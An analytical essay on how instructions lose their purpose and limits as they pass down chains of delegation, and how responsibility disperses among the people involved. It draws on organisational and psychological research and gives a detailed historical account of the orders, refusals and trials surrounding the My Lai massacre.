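# How Instructions Lose Precision and Responsibility Disperses Along Chains of Delegation

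## What happens to instructions and to responsibility when work is passed down

Delegation means giving a task to someone else to carry out on one's behalf. If that person passes on all or part of the task, they create a chain of delegation. Armies, companies and government agencies depend on such chains, and so do newer software systems in which one AI agent assigns work to others. The principal, at the head of the chain, wants the task done. Intermediaries receive the instruction and pass it on, and the executor at the end performs the act. The instruction may change along the way, and when harm results, it may be hard to settle who is responsible.

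A small case shows how instructions lose precision and responsibility disperses. The owner of an apartment building worries that branches will damage the roof in the autumn storms. She asks her property manager to have the trees by the north wall cut back, but to leave the old pear tree as it is because a tenant planted it. The manager writes to a gardening firm. The firm's foreman fills in a job sheet, and on Thursday morning a worker cuts four trees, including the pear, down to three metres.

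| Transfer | Action | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to manager | Cut the trees back | Keep branches off the roof in storms | Leave the pear tree |
| Manager to foreman | Cut back the trees along the north wall by the end of September | (missing) | Leave the pear tree |
| Foreman to worker | Cut four trees to three metres, Thursday, 8 a.m. | (missing) | (missing) |

An instruction has three parts: the action, its purpose, and the limits on what the person may do to carry it out. The order that reached the worker was far more exact than the one the owner gave, but it no longer included the purpose or the limit.

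The action gains detail because people need that detail to start work. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes a military rule under which higher authorities give shorter and more general orders, and each lower command adds whatever precision it finds necessary. The foreman, for example, had to choose a day and a height. A missing limit does not stop anyone from starting. The worker could begin on Thursday without knowing about the pear, and nothing on the job sheet gave him a reason to ask. Knowing the purpose might still have saved the tree, because a worker who knew about the roof could have noticed that the pear did not reach it.

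### Where vagueness comes from

Some vagueness arises because people shorten or misread instructions as they pass them on. Some is there because the principal wants to leave decisions to the executor, who will know more about the situation on the day. And some protects a speaker who wants a result but does not want anyone to be able to show that he asked for it.

Of the ways instructions lose precision, leaving subordinates discretion is the easiest to defend. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct path to a solution differed from the prescribed one in 78% of cases. They also cite research on nuclear power plants, which found that some operators kept to the rules when circumstances called for something else, while others improvised without the knowledge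 or guidance to do it well. Fixing every step encourages subordinates to follow rules blindly, but if a principal leaves everything open, several subordinates may act in ways that conflict.

Armies issue orders with a statement of commander's intent, which sets out the operation's purpose and intended result so that subordinates can abandon the plan and still serve its aim. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a doctrine manual since replaced, traces this style of command to the German *Auftragstaktik*, under which officers had a duty to do whatever they judged the situation required.

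Shattuck and Woods tested how well commander's intent works in four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and wrote his own order from it, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then wrote their orders and briefed them back to him. An investigator then presented everyone with two developments the written plan did not cover. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, a company had succeeded unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do, and they said what they would do, thinking aloud on video. He then judged whether their answers matched his intent.

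Four company commanders in each of four battalions faced two developments, which made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders found a match in 17 of them, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods thought this figure was too high. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right answer by coincidence. In three more, the decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted them because his subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches in 32 episodes, or 34%.

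The company commanders who failed generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Some would not leave their assigned mission even when an event on an adjacent part of the battlefield endangered the wider operation. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, an article on the same study, Shattuck adds that some superiors and subordinates disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay". The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and he saw no sign that longer service helped.

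The 34% does not estimate how often ordinary orders miscarry, because the sample was only sixteen company commanders and the investigator designed the developments so that the plan would not cover them. It is still a poor result for a chain with a single link, in which the subordinates had the intent in writing and had already briefed their own plans to the man who wrote it. They had received his words but had difficulty applying them to a situation he had not pictured.

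Vagueness that protects the speaker is harder to study because it works best when it leaves no record. The psychologist Albert Bandura describes it in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). He argues that authorities rarely accept responsibility for harmful conduct openly. They approve it indirectly and avoid asking the obvious questions, so they remain uninformed. If the practice becomes public, they claim there was a misunderstanding or blame an overzealous subordinate. His example is what a U.S. secretary of state told a presidential adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, the scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran in the 1980s: "Just tell me what I need to know." Bandura illustrates the pattern but does not measure it, and motive is difficult to prove in a single case. A superior who gives few details may be protecting himself, but he may also trust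 his subordinates or be busy.

Any of these speakers could say "deal with the trees", but what they leave out helps to tell them apart. A commander who grants discretion explains the purpose and the limits carefully and leaves the method open. A speaker who is protecting himself makes the result he wants clear enough but leaves the limits, and his own approval, vague. How the speaker reacts to a question is another clue. The owner of the building would gladly have repeated what she said about the pear, whereas someone who needs to be able to deny an order would rather not be asked. Neither clue is conclusive, because a person can always describe evasion afterwards as trust.

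### How small losses add up

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) gave loss in transmission a simple mathematical form. He argued that firms do not grow without limit partly because each added level of management weakens control from the top. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed stories and pictures along a line, each working from the previous person's version. In one series, a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat after eighteen people had redrawn it. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, yet Bartlett's subjects could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

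Williamson's central quantity is *a*, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. It lies between 0 and 1. If an organization has *n* levels, an instruction from the top makes *n* − 1 transfers to reach the bottom. Williamson assumes in the simple version that *a* is the same at every transfer, and that no level restores what a higher one has lost. The fraction left at the bottom is then

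A = a^(n−1).

With *a* at 0.9 and six transfers, A is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Nobody did badly, since each person satisfied nine tenths of what reached him, yet nearly half of the original intention is lost.

The same arithmetic applies to a list of limits, if one reads 0.9 as a probability. Suppose a principal sets five limits, and each has a 0.9 chance of surviving each of three transfers. A given limit reaches the executor with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. All five reach him with probability 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. On average he receives between three and four of the five. That may be worse than receiving none, because a list of four limits looks complete.

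Marris and Mueller (1980) disputed that losses multiply along the chain. In their model, errors grow linearly with the chain's length, so losing a tenth at each transfer would leave 0.4 of the original after six transfers. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reply that a link can only damage what has reached it undamaged, so each loss applies to a shrinking remainder. Their reply seems right for a chain that only relays messages.

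The figure of 0.9 is invented, and both examples assume that each loss is independent of the others, which is often untrue in real chains. An intermediary who cuts the last paragraph of a message, for example, may remove every limit at once. If the five limits always survive or vanish together, the average loss is the same, but the chance that all of them arrive rises from 0.21 to 0.73, and the chance that none arrives rises from about 0.0015 to 0.27.

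The examples also assume that nobody checks back, but the loss at each transfer depends on how people organize the transfer. Hospitals and laboratories have made checking routine. *Critical insights*, a study of how a laboratory reports urgent results, cites a survey of 121 institutions in which the listener repeated the message back to the caller in 96% of calls about urgent results. Training and standard formats can also reduce the loss. According to *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients’ Handover Quality*, staff at shift changes failed to hand over 18% of patients before they had training and a checklist, and 6% afterwards, while the average handover grew from 1.22 to 1.58 minutes. This was only a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* reports that physicians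 remembered 16% more of the key information after the introduction of a structured format.

The examples also leave out verbatim copying. If the manager had forwarded the owner's words and the foreman had stapled them to the job sheet, the worker would have had the limit in front of him. But copying protects only the wording, as the company commanders with their written statements of intent showed.

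Williamson's single *a* also obscures a difference between kinds of content. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* uses 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare supervising people by their results with supervising how they do the work. Control by results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while control of behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because local conditions determined it. The study concerns styles of supervision, so any conclusion about single instructions is an inference. But limits usually concern how someone reaches a result, so this evidence suggests that a target would lose less on its way down a hierarchy than the restrictions on how to meet it.

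Information also has to come back up, or the principal will not know that anything is missing. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a superior and a perfectly honest subordinate over 100 rounds of orders and reports. The superior's orders were only as good as her information, which depended on how well she knew what to ask for. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the quality of answers falls faster than the quality of requests. No collapse occurred in an earlier version where the two fell in proportion. The researchers say that the model proves nothing, but it illustrates a weakness in checking back as a remedy, because a principal who has lost touch with the work may no longer know what to ask.

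### From lost instructions to lost responsibility

Anyone along a chain could ask that question or restore a missing limit, but whether anyone does depends partly on whether they think it is up to them. The best-known experiment on this point, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), did not involve a chain of delegation. New York students sat alone in separate rooms for what they believed was a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to be having one. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more people were listening.

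When students thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before his voice cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak. With one other supposed listener, 62% did, and with four, 31% did. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right, so they did not seem indifferent.

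Darley and Latané's explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible for helping when several share the duty. They distinguish this from diffusion of blame, in which each onlooker has less to fear for doing nothing, and from the thought that somebody else may already be helping. A larger group strengthens all three, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The students said that the presence of others had made no difference to them, so Darley and Latané had to infer the weaker sense of responsibility from their behaviour.

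People in a chain are in a different position from these bystanders, who could not see or consult one another and only one of whom had to help. Darley and Latané give the probability that at least one of *n* onlookers helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each person's own probability of helping. With five onlookers at 31% each, the probability of someone helping by the time the voice cut out is 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener, although help would have come later. The extra onlookers made up for individual hesitation. In a chain, each additional intermediary is instead another chance to lose a limit, since every one of them has to pass it on. Extra people may still help when it comes to refusal, because any one of them can decline to go further, provided that nobody simply gives the task to someone more willing.

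Unlike bystanders, who only fail to intervene, people in a chain contribute to the act itself and have orders to point to. Bandura calls this excuse displacement of responsibility, in which people see their conduct as dictated by an authority and do not feel that it is their own. He counts both displacement and diffusion as forms of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people with ordinary moral standards keep those standards from restraining them. In his usage, diffusion can come from group decisions, collective action, or a division of labour in which each job looks harmless. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants who believed they were giving electric shocks chose harsher punishments when they decided as a group than when each decided alone.

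An intermediary in a chain can use both excuses, pointing upwards to whoever gave the order and downwards to whoever carried it out. Bandura thinks that such people disengage most easily of all. In his account, an obedient official may feel a strong duty to his superiors and no accountability for the effects of what he does. The foreman who has his crew on site at eight sharp is conscientious, but that does not protect the pear tree. Bandura's historical evidence calls for some caution, because part of it consists of what perpetrators said afterwards, and "I was following orders" is a legal defence as well as a report of a state of mind. Kelman and Hamilton, whose work he cites, use the term "crimes of obedience" for illegal or immoral acts committed in response to orders from authority.

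"Responsibility" has at least four meanings, and the same person need not be responsible in every sense. The worker may feel responsible for the pear, although he had no way of knowing. The tenant may blame the owner, because the owner is the only one she has met. The gardening firm may be liable, meaning that the law or a contract obliges it to pay, whichever of its employees made the mistake. Moral responsibility depends on what each person knew or should have found out, and what he could have done about it. By that standard the foreman is most responsible, since he had the limit in writing and left it off the job sheet.

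Darley and Latané's results concern only how responsible people feel. A person who feels less responsible because others were involved may be just as morally responsible as if he had acted alone. Outsiders face a separate difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. So many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to find anyone to hold responsible for it. The tenant would have to see the owner's request, the manager's letter and the job sheet to know whom to blame, and the owner's request was never written down.

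## My Lai: how the order changed on its way down

Investigators found no written order for the attack on Son My either. American officers believed that Son My, a South Vietnamese village, was the base of an enemy battalion, the 48th Viet Cong. On the morning of 16 March 1968, a company of infantry landed beside My Lai 4, one of the village's subhamlets, and found mostly old men, women and children. The U.S. Army's inquiry, led by Lieutenant General William Peers, estimated that American troops massacred at least 175 civilians during the operation, and possibly more than 400.

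The inquiry concluded that the massacre resulted primarily from the nature of the orders. According to its findings, archived online by Famous Trials, each lower level of command embellished the order and the accompanying intelligence, until the soldiers pictured Son My as an armed camp with hardly any civilians. Kelman and Hamilton (1989), in *The My Lai Massacre*, use the operation as their main example of a crime of obedience and of how rarely an order is still clear when it reaches the people who carry it out.

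The chain of command from the brigade down to the soldiers ran through four officers. Colonel Oran Henderson commanded the brigade, and Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker commanded the task force that planned and ran the operation. Captain Ernest Medina led Charlie Company, and Lieutenant William Calley led one of its platoons.

### The briefings of 15 March

Henderson had taken over the brigade that same day. In the early afternoon he told Barker's officers that their units had failed in earlier operations because they did not press the enemy closely enough. Several of them recalled that he spoke of eliminating the 48th Battalion "once and for all". Medina recalled that Henderson also complained that slow troops gave men, women and children time to carry off the weapons of the dead. Nobody else at the briefing confirmed this, although Barker's operations officer described an earlier fight in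 which two armed women recovered a mortar. If Medina was right, women and children were first mentioned in this chain of orders as people who helped the enemy. The inquiry's account of the talk includes no instruction about how to treat them, and Henderson left before Barker's staff gave the detailed orders.

Barker and his intelligence officer, Captain Eugene Kotouc, described the area's civilians as active sympathizers with the Viet Cong. Several witnesses recalled both men saying that most of the inhabitants would have left for market by seven in the morning. There was also talk, on that day or another, of leaflets and loudspeakers that had warned people to leave. The inquiry found no record of a leaflet drop or broadcast aimed at My Lai 4 in the first twenty days of March, and the leaflets and broadcasts in the surrounding area had not told anyone to evacuate. The enemy's position was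 also uncertain. Medina came away expecting 200 to 250 soldiers in My Lai 4, while two majors testified that the task force's command group had placed the enemy headquarters in a different hamlet.

Barker seems to have had some doubts about the market story. Two of his staff officers testified that he thought civilians would probably be in My Lai 4 when the artillery opened fire, and that he decided to shell it anyway to limit casualties among his own troops. So he had considered the civilians when he planned the artillery, but his orders made no provision for them.

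According to the inquiry's summary, in Famous Trials' *The Son My Village Incident*, Barker ordered Medina to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the food, and gave no instructions for safeguarding noncombatants. The inquiry's detailed account is more cautious, because witnesses disagreed about whether Barker ordered the destruction or only implied it. Medina said that during a helicopter flight over the area, Barker explicitly told him to destroy My Lai 4, but apparently no one else on the flight heard this. The inquiry found no substantial evidence that Barker ordered the killing of civilians, but it thought that because he said little or nothing about them, his orders could be read as permission to fire on anyone. Barker died in a helicopter crash that June, so he could not clear this up.

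Barker may have left out a limit that his superiors had set, or they may not have set one. The Peers inquiry found that written policies at every level of command in 1968 clearly required soldiers to protect noncombatants. A report by the news agency IPS, published by Common Dreams (2008), disputes this. IPS obtained the relevant directive and concluded that its policy of humane treatment did not cover civilians in areas under long-term Communist rule, such as My Lai. If so, responsibility would extend to General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam. The two accounts disagree about where the limit was lost, but in neither does Barker give it to his company commanders.

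Medina spoke to most of Charlie Company as a group. Kelman and Hamilton place the address at the end of an emotional funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap, though witnesses before the inquiry disagreed about whether the funeral took place that day or earlier. He drew the plan on the ground with a stick and warned the men that the enemy would outnumber them about two to one and they would probably land under fire. The inquiry considered it proven that he ordered them to burn the village and kill the livestock. Many of the men also remembered him talking about the company's recent losses and calling the operation a chance to get even.

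Witnesses disagree about whether Medina told the soldiers to kill the inhabitants. The Nation quotes a squad leader, Sergeant Charles West, who remembered an order to destroy My Lai "and everything in it". Another squad leader recalled Medina saying that he had orders to kill everybody in the village. James Bergthold, a soldier in Calley's platoon, testified that Medina did not say this, but that he himself heard men talking as though everyone was to die. Medina said he had learned at Barker's briefing that there would be no civilians in the village. Other witnesses recalled Barker and Kotouc saying that *most* civilians would be gone. That qualification, the only hint that soldiers might meet someone they had to spare, was lost somewhere between the briefing and Medina's testimony.

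The inquiry concluded, without having to settle Medina's exact words, that a significant number of his men had little or no doubt that anyone still in My Lai 4 was an enemy, and that their mission was to destroy the enemy. A soldier who believed both would think he had orders to kill everyone there, whether or not Medina had said so. The inquiry found no substantial evidence that Medina discussed what to do if some villagers had stayed at home.

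Captain Earl Michles of Company B had heard the same briefing from Barker. One officer remembered him telling his platoon leaders to "clean the place out", but he did not assemble his men as Medina did. Most of them recalled routine instructions, though three thought they were to shoot anyone they found. The Nation reports that Michles gave his squad leaders the same message as Medina, but most of this testimony does not support so strong a claim. Yet Company A was the only one of the task force's three companies in which the inquiry found no positive sign of war crimes. Leaving the limit out of the order seems to have been dangerous even without a funeral and talk of revenge.

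### The order to kill

Charlie Company began landing at 7.30. Medina reported that the landing zone was free of enemy fire. By his account, a pilot then contradicted him over the radio, and he warned his platoon leaders that they were under fire. The task force's log recorded the first landing as quiet. The inquiry thought this warning, if he gave it, may have removed the last restraint on what followed.

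The Second Platoon, under Lieutenant Stephen Brooks, started killing people as soon as it entered My Lai 4. In about forty minutes its men killed at least 50 and perhaps as many as 100 villagers and took no prisoners. It is unclear what Brooks had told them beforehand.

Calley's platoon also shot people who ran, but it rounded up many others. Shortly after eight o'clock, Private Paul Meadlo was guarding a group that he estimated at thirty to fifty people. Calley told him "you know what to do with" them. Meadlo kept guarding them. Ten or fifteen minutes later Calley came back and asked why they were not dead. Meadlo said he had not known that he was supposed to kill them. "I want them dead," Calley answered, and began to shoot. Meadlo fired too, and witnesses saw him crying as he did. In archival testimony broadcast by PBS, a witness gives a shorter version in which Calley says "Take care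 of 'em" and then adds that he means kill them.

If everyone in the platoon had understood Medina's orders to mean killing every inhabitant, the soldiers would have had little reason to guard anyone, and Calley would not have had to explain himself. Lieutenant Calley's explicit order to the private is the first order to kill villagers that does not depend on disputed memories of a briefing. He gave it only after his vaguer order had failed to produce the killing. He always maintained that he was carrying out Medina's orders.

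The order therefore became more exact on its way down, as the gardeners' instruction did, but it lost any rule for protecting civilians early. Barker specified the landing zones and the artillery, and Medina specified the burning, but on the available evidence neither repeated such a rule. Medina had the last good chance to supply one before the landing. He could have asked Barker what to do with anyone who had not gone to market, or told his men to hold those people unharmed.

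An explicit limit had some effect even when it came late. Between about 9.15 and 9.30 Medina radioed Brooks, whose Second Platoon had by then killed and raped villagers in the neighbouring subhamlet of Binh Tay, to stop the killing. The platoon gathered the fifty or sixty remaining villagers and let them go without further harm. It is unclear whether the other platoons received the same order, and members of the company went on killing until at least 10.15. The task force's operations officer later ordered Medina to stop as well.

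### Those who refused

Some soldiers refused to kill even when Calley ordered it directly. Private James Dursi testified that when Meadlo, crying, yelled at him to shoot, he stood still and answered, "I can't! I won't!" Specialist Ronald Grzesik testified that he refused when Calley told him to "finish them off." Grzesik claimed under oath not to know whom Calley meant, although he had earlier indicated that he had a good idea.

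Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who was flying a scout helicopter overhead, first tried to get help for wounded civilians. He marked them with smoke so that soldiers could treat them, but Kelman and Hamilton report that the soldiers killed them instead. His radio could reach only one of the two gunships flying with him, so his messages passed through both before they got to the task force. After those two transfers, one of his requests for aid reached Barker as a report of eight or nine people with military equipment. Barker sent Medina to collect the equipment, and nothing indicates that Medina found any. Medina later admitted that he shot a woman on the way. The inquiry thought that the gunship crews had misunderstood Thompson.

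Thompson then landed near a bunker where twelve to sixteen villagers were hiding. He told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they shot at the villagers, and persuaded another pilot to fly the group out. Kelman and Hamilton identify the soldiers as Calley's, but according to the inquiry, the lieutenant Thompson confronted was probably Brooks.

These refusals are evidence that the chain of command did not force the outcome. Dursi and Grzesik belonged to the same company as Meadlo and faced the same lieutenant. As Kelman and Hamilton point out, Calley could hardly claim that his orders had looked reasonable when enlisted men had seen that something was wrong with them. The inquiry found that many soldiers in the brigade lacked adequate training in what to do about plainly illegal orders, so the men who refused may have had little instruction to rely on.

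But refusing did not protect the villagers as long as others would shoot. Dursi kept his rifle down, but the firing around him went on for a couple of minutes. Calley sent Grzesik back into the village to help with the search. Thompson could do more because he was outside Calley's chain of command, had armed men with him and could remove the victims. He still saved only a small number, and the inquiry judged most attempts to stop the crimes too feeble or too late.

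### Kelman and Hamilton's explanation

Kelman and Hamilton focus on what weakened the inhibitions that normally stop people from killing, more than on what drove the soldiers to kill. They name three processes.

Authorization is the process most closely tied to the wording of orders. It works much like Bandura's displacement of responsibility. Once a legitimate authority orders, encourages or merely permits an act, the duty to obey replaces people's ordinary moral standards. Even without an explicit command, subordinates may treat an act as allowed if their superior makes it clear that he will not punish it.

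Routinization involves the division of labour, which Bandura counts among the sources of diffusion of responsibility. When each person repeats one small step, nobody has an obvious occasion to ask what the steps add up to. Kelman and Hamilton also include euphemisms under routinization, such as "pacification" in Vietnam and the SS's code names for killing. These harmless-sounding names help people avoid thinking about what they are doing.

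In dehumanization, the perpetrators stop seeing the victims as individuals and as members of a community in which people care for one another, and see them only as a category. The killing makes this worse, because participants can justify what they see only by believing that the victims deserve it.

The evidence from My Lai supports authorization and dehumanization better than routinization. Calley testified that he had not thought in terms of men, women and children, because "they were all classified the same" as enemy soldiers. According to Time's *My Lai*, Meadlo corrected the judge at Calley's trial for calling the victims Vietnamese instead of Viet Cong. Kelman and Hamilton acknowledge that routinization shields people more easily when they take part from a desk or a bomber, and for My Lai they rely largely on Calley's remark that it was "no great deal". The soldiers in the village could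 see the people they were shooting, and several were visibly distressed. Routinization fits the staff officers better, since the massacre reached them as a series of figures.

Those figures may have worked as an instruction. The main measure of military success in Vietnam was the body count, the number of enemy soldiers killed, and Kelman and Hamilton note that the military commonly classed any Vietnamese it killed as Viet Cong. In effect, the army had set a target with no limit. A platoon leader who knew how deaths were counted needed no special order to see that a dead villager would improve his results as much as a dead soldier would.

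By 8.40 that morning the task force had credited Charlie Company with 84 enemy dead. By evening it had reported 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons for the whole operation. So few weapons for so many dead should have raised questions, but in February the same task force had reported 80 enemy dead and no captured weapons after three days in the area. If Medina remembered correctly, Henderson had complained that too many weapons had got away, but he does not seem to have asked whether the dead had been armed.

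Soldiers could also infer approval from what commanders tolerated. Kelman and Hamilton argue that soldiers had reason to expect approval because the authorities had rarely punished such acts. Commanders also used tactics that treated civilians as expendable, such as bombing whole villages suspected of sheltering guerrillas. Meadlo told the court that Medina had been at a ditch full of bodies, and asked why Medina had not stopped the killing. If Medina was there, the soldiers could have taken his silence as consent. But Meadlo had his own conduct to defend, and the inquiry placed Medina still inside the hamlet, to the west, when Calley's platoon shot the people in the ditch.

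The body count cannot explain My Lai by itself, since it applied to units throughout Vietnam. Kelman and Hamilton claim only that it was "not totally bizarre" for Calley to think he was adding to his count as a good officer should. That makes his reading of the situation understandable, but it does not establish what he was thinking on the morning of 16 March.

### Obedience, conviction and hindsight

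Jerrold Post and Lara Panis later applied the framework to Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused and humiliated detainees. Prison guards work in very different conditions from infantry attacking a village, so the application suggests that the three processes are not limited to combat. But it does little to test them, because Post and Panis were explaining abuse that had already happened. One could probably find some permission from above, some routine and some contempt for the victims in almost any wartime atrocity.

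A better test would compare units that had the same orders and behaved differently. Company A does not provide that comparison, because its men spent 16 March in blocking positions north of Son My and did not enter My Lai 4. Kelman and Hamilton explain differences between people partly by their attitudes to authority. Some people obey to stay out of trouble, some obey because they see it as their duty, and others judge orders by their own values and are more willing to refuse. This is a plausible account of Dursi, but Kelman and Hamilton studied these attitudes in surveys of the American public, so their work cannot show which kind of person he was before Calley gave the order.

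Two reviewers of Kelman and Hamilton's book doubted that "obedience" described all the conduct in it. One of them, Tyler (1990), in *The Social Psychology of Authority*, objects that the people in the book mostly seem reluctant and torn, while organizations also have "good soldiers" who work out what their superiors want and eagerly exceed their formal duties to provide it. He thinks this describes the officers at My Lai well, since Kelman and Hamilton themselves call Medina upwardly mobile and eager. It would also help explain how a vague order can lead to extreme conduct, because ambitious subordinates may compete to supply what the order leaves out. Meadlo, who wept as he fired, fits Kelman and Hamilton's picture better, so the same chain of command probably contained both kinds of people.

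Isenman (1990), reviewing Kelman and Hamilton's book *Crimes of Obedience*, distinguishes people who obey without considering whether an order is right from people who act for their own reasons and happen to have permission. He suspects that the book often mistakes the second kind for the first. Calley's use of superior orders as a defence may show only that his lawyers were competent. Kelman and Hamilton concede that, in some of their cases, it is reasonable to ask whether the plea of obedience is cynical. The rapes at My Lai clearly illustrate Isenman's point. No evidence suggests that anyone ordered them, and although the men may have expected to go unpunished, this does not explain why they wanted to commit rape.

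The inquiry's witnesses also spoke often of revenge. One sergeant recalled a feeling in the company that they were going to "wreak some vengeance on someone". Kelman and Hamilton accept that the killers were angry, but they think the anger mainly resulted from the violence and helped the men justify and continue it. That does not fit this testimony, in which the men already wanted revenge the evening before. Their better reply is that hatred alone seldom produces an organized massacre. Every war has frustrated and vengeful soldiers, so one still has to explain why nobody restrained these men. On this view, the explanation includes both the men's anger and the missing limit, since Medina appealed to the anger in the speech that left out the civilians.

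Kelman and Hamilton acknowledge that by the time of the trials everyone involved was a defendant or had reason to fear becoming one, and that memories in such circumstances are often self-serving. Soldiers had an interest in saying that Medina had ordered them to kill everybody, and Medina had an interest in denying it. Other statements went against the speaker's interests. Bergthold gave up a convenient excuse for his platoon when he said that Medina had not ordered everyone killed, and Barker's staff made themselves look bad by testifying that he had expected civilians to be under the shelling. The evidence that the briefings contained no protection for civilians is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular order to kill before Calley returned to Meadlo.

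Tyler also asks why illegal orders arise. Kelman and Hamilton concentrate on the people who receive such orders and say much less about the people who create them. The leaders who designed the war's policies were well educated and did not directly order a massacre, but Tyler suggests that they may have tacitly encouraged one through policies, such as rural pacification, that their subordinates took as approval.

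## My Lai: who was held responsible

None of the leaders who designed those policies stood trial for My Lai. Investigators examined the actions of more than thirty soldiers and civilians. *The My Lai Massacre* reports that over half of them faced charges or some form of discipline, but courts-martial convicted only Calley.

| Person and command | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Major General Samuel Koster, division | Failing to report the massacre | Charges dropped; censure and demotion by one grade |
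| Colonel Oran Henderson, brigade | Helping to cover up the massacre | Acquittal, December 1971 |
| Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, task force | None | Died in June 1968, before the investigation |
| Captain Ernest Medina, company | Failing to stop killings by his men; shooting a woman | Acquittal, September 1971 |
| Lieutenant William Calley, platoon | Murder of 102 people | Conviction for murdering at least 22, March 1971 |
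| Two sergeants in Calley's company | Assault with intent to commit murder | Acquittals |

According to TIME's *The Clamor Over Calley*, the generals' penalties were mild enough that the Army could be accused of singling out a young platoon leader to take the blame.

Calley's punishment was reduced in stages. The court-martial sentenced him to hard labour for life on 31 March 1971. Just after the verdict, President Nixon ordered house arrest in place of military prison and promised to review the case himself. Kelman and Hamilton suspect that this influenced the later reductions. That August, the general commanding Fort Benning cut the term to twenty years, according to the federal appeals decision *Calley v. Callaway* (5th Cir. 1975). The Secretary of the Army halved that to ten in 1974. Calley served about three years, mostly in his own apartment. A federal judge granted his petition for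 release in 1974, according to *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1975, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1976.

### Why Calley was the easiest to convict

No one could be prosecuted for much of the killing at My Lai. Late in the morning, soldiers from several platoons mixed together while some of them raped and killed survivors, and investigators could not establish who had done what. Kelman and Hamilton argue that Calley's mass executions were different because the victims were standing still under guard. Witnesses could see who was shooting, the shooting was plainly intentional, and military law explicitly forbade killing unarmed prisoners.

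The jury convicted Calley of far fewer deaths than the prosecution alleged. He was first charged with murdering at least 30 people on a trail, but medical experts examining an Army photographer's pictures could find only one body whose wounds had certainly killed at once. The jury convicted him of one murder there. At a drainage ditch, he was charged with at least 70 murders and convicted of at least 20. The jury also convicted him of murdering an old man and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder. The total of 22 murders is the number the jury considered proven, and the real number was probably much higher.

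Prosecutors needed a different kind of proof at each step up the chain of command. Several soldiers had seen Calley shoot or heard him order others to, and he admitted firing into the ditch with his rifle within five feet of the people in it. To convict Medina, prosecutors had to prove what he had said the evening before or what he had known during the morning. To convict Henderson, they had to prove what he had done with reports that reached him afterwards.

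Being close to the killing was not enough by itself for a soldier to be held responsible. According to a Pentagon paper described in The New York Sun's *Of My Lai And Haditha*, the Army dismissed charges against ten of thirteen soldiers accused of firing on civilians or ordering others to do so, because it had too little direct evidence. Private Meadlo stood beside Calley and fired too, but he testified under immunity. Calley was both an intermediary and an executor, so his subordinates could describe the orders he gave, and he could not claim that he had only passed on a message.

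### The defence of superior orders

Calley's main defence was that Medina had ordered him to kill everyone in My Lai 4. Under American military law, a soldier could normally presume that an order was lawful, and obeying an unlawful order was sometimes an excuse. The trial judge, Colonel Reid Kennedy, explained to the jury of combat veterans when obedience was an excuse.

The judge ruled that any order to kill unresisting people in American custody was illegal, whichever side those people had supported. The jurors had to decide whether Calley had acted under such an order. Unless they were sure beyond reasonable doubt that he had not, they had to ask whether he actually knew the order was unlawful. If he did, the defence of obeying orders failed. If they were not sure that he knew, they had to ask whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known in the same circumstances.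 If the answer was clearly yes, the defence failed. If they had a reasonable doubt about that as well, they had to acquit.

The last step is the controversial one, because it lets a court convict a soldier who honestly believed he had to obey. On appeal, Calley's lawyers asked for a more lenient test, under which the order would have to be so obviously illegal that a person of "the commonest understanding" would see it. An Army War College essay cited in the appeal judgment objected that the existing test let courts punish a slow-witted soldier for murder when his real fault was negligence. Chief Judge Darden, in *United States v. Calley*, dissented partly because he thought the test too strict for combat. Under it, men like Tyler's "good soldiers," whose training and attitude made them enthusiastic about following orders, could face serious punishment.

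Judge Quinn wrote the lead opinion in *United States v. Calley*, which upheld the conviction in 1973. He accepted that nobody could expect a soldier under fire to make refined legal judgments. But killing a prisoner had been murder under American law for a century, and he thought an order to kill infants was so plainly illegal that the choice between the two tests could not have changed the verdict. Calley had also admitted knowing that soldiers had to treat prisoners with respect, and that they usually questioned villagers and released those who could account for themselves.

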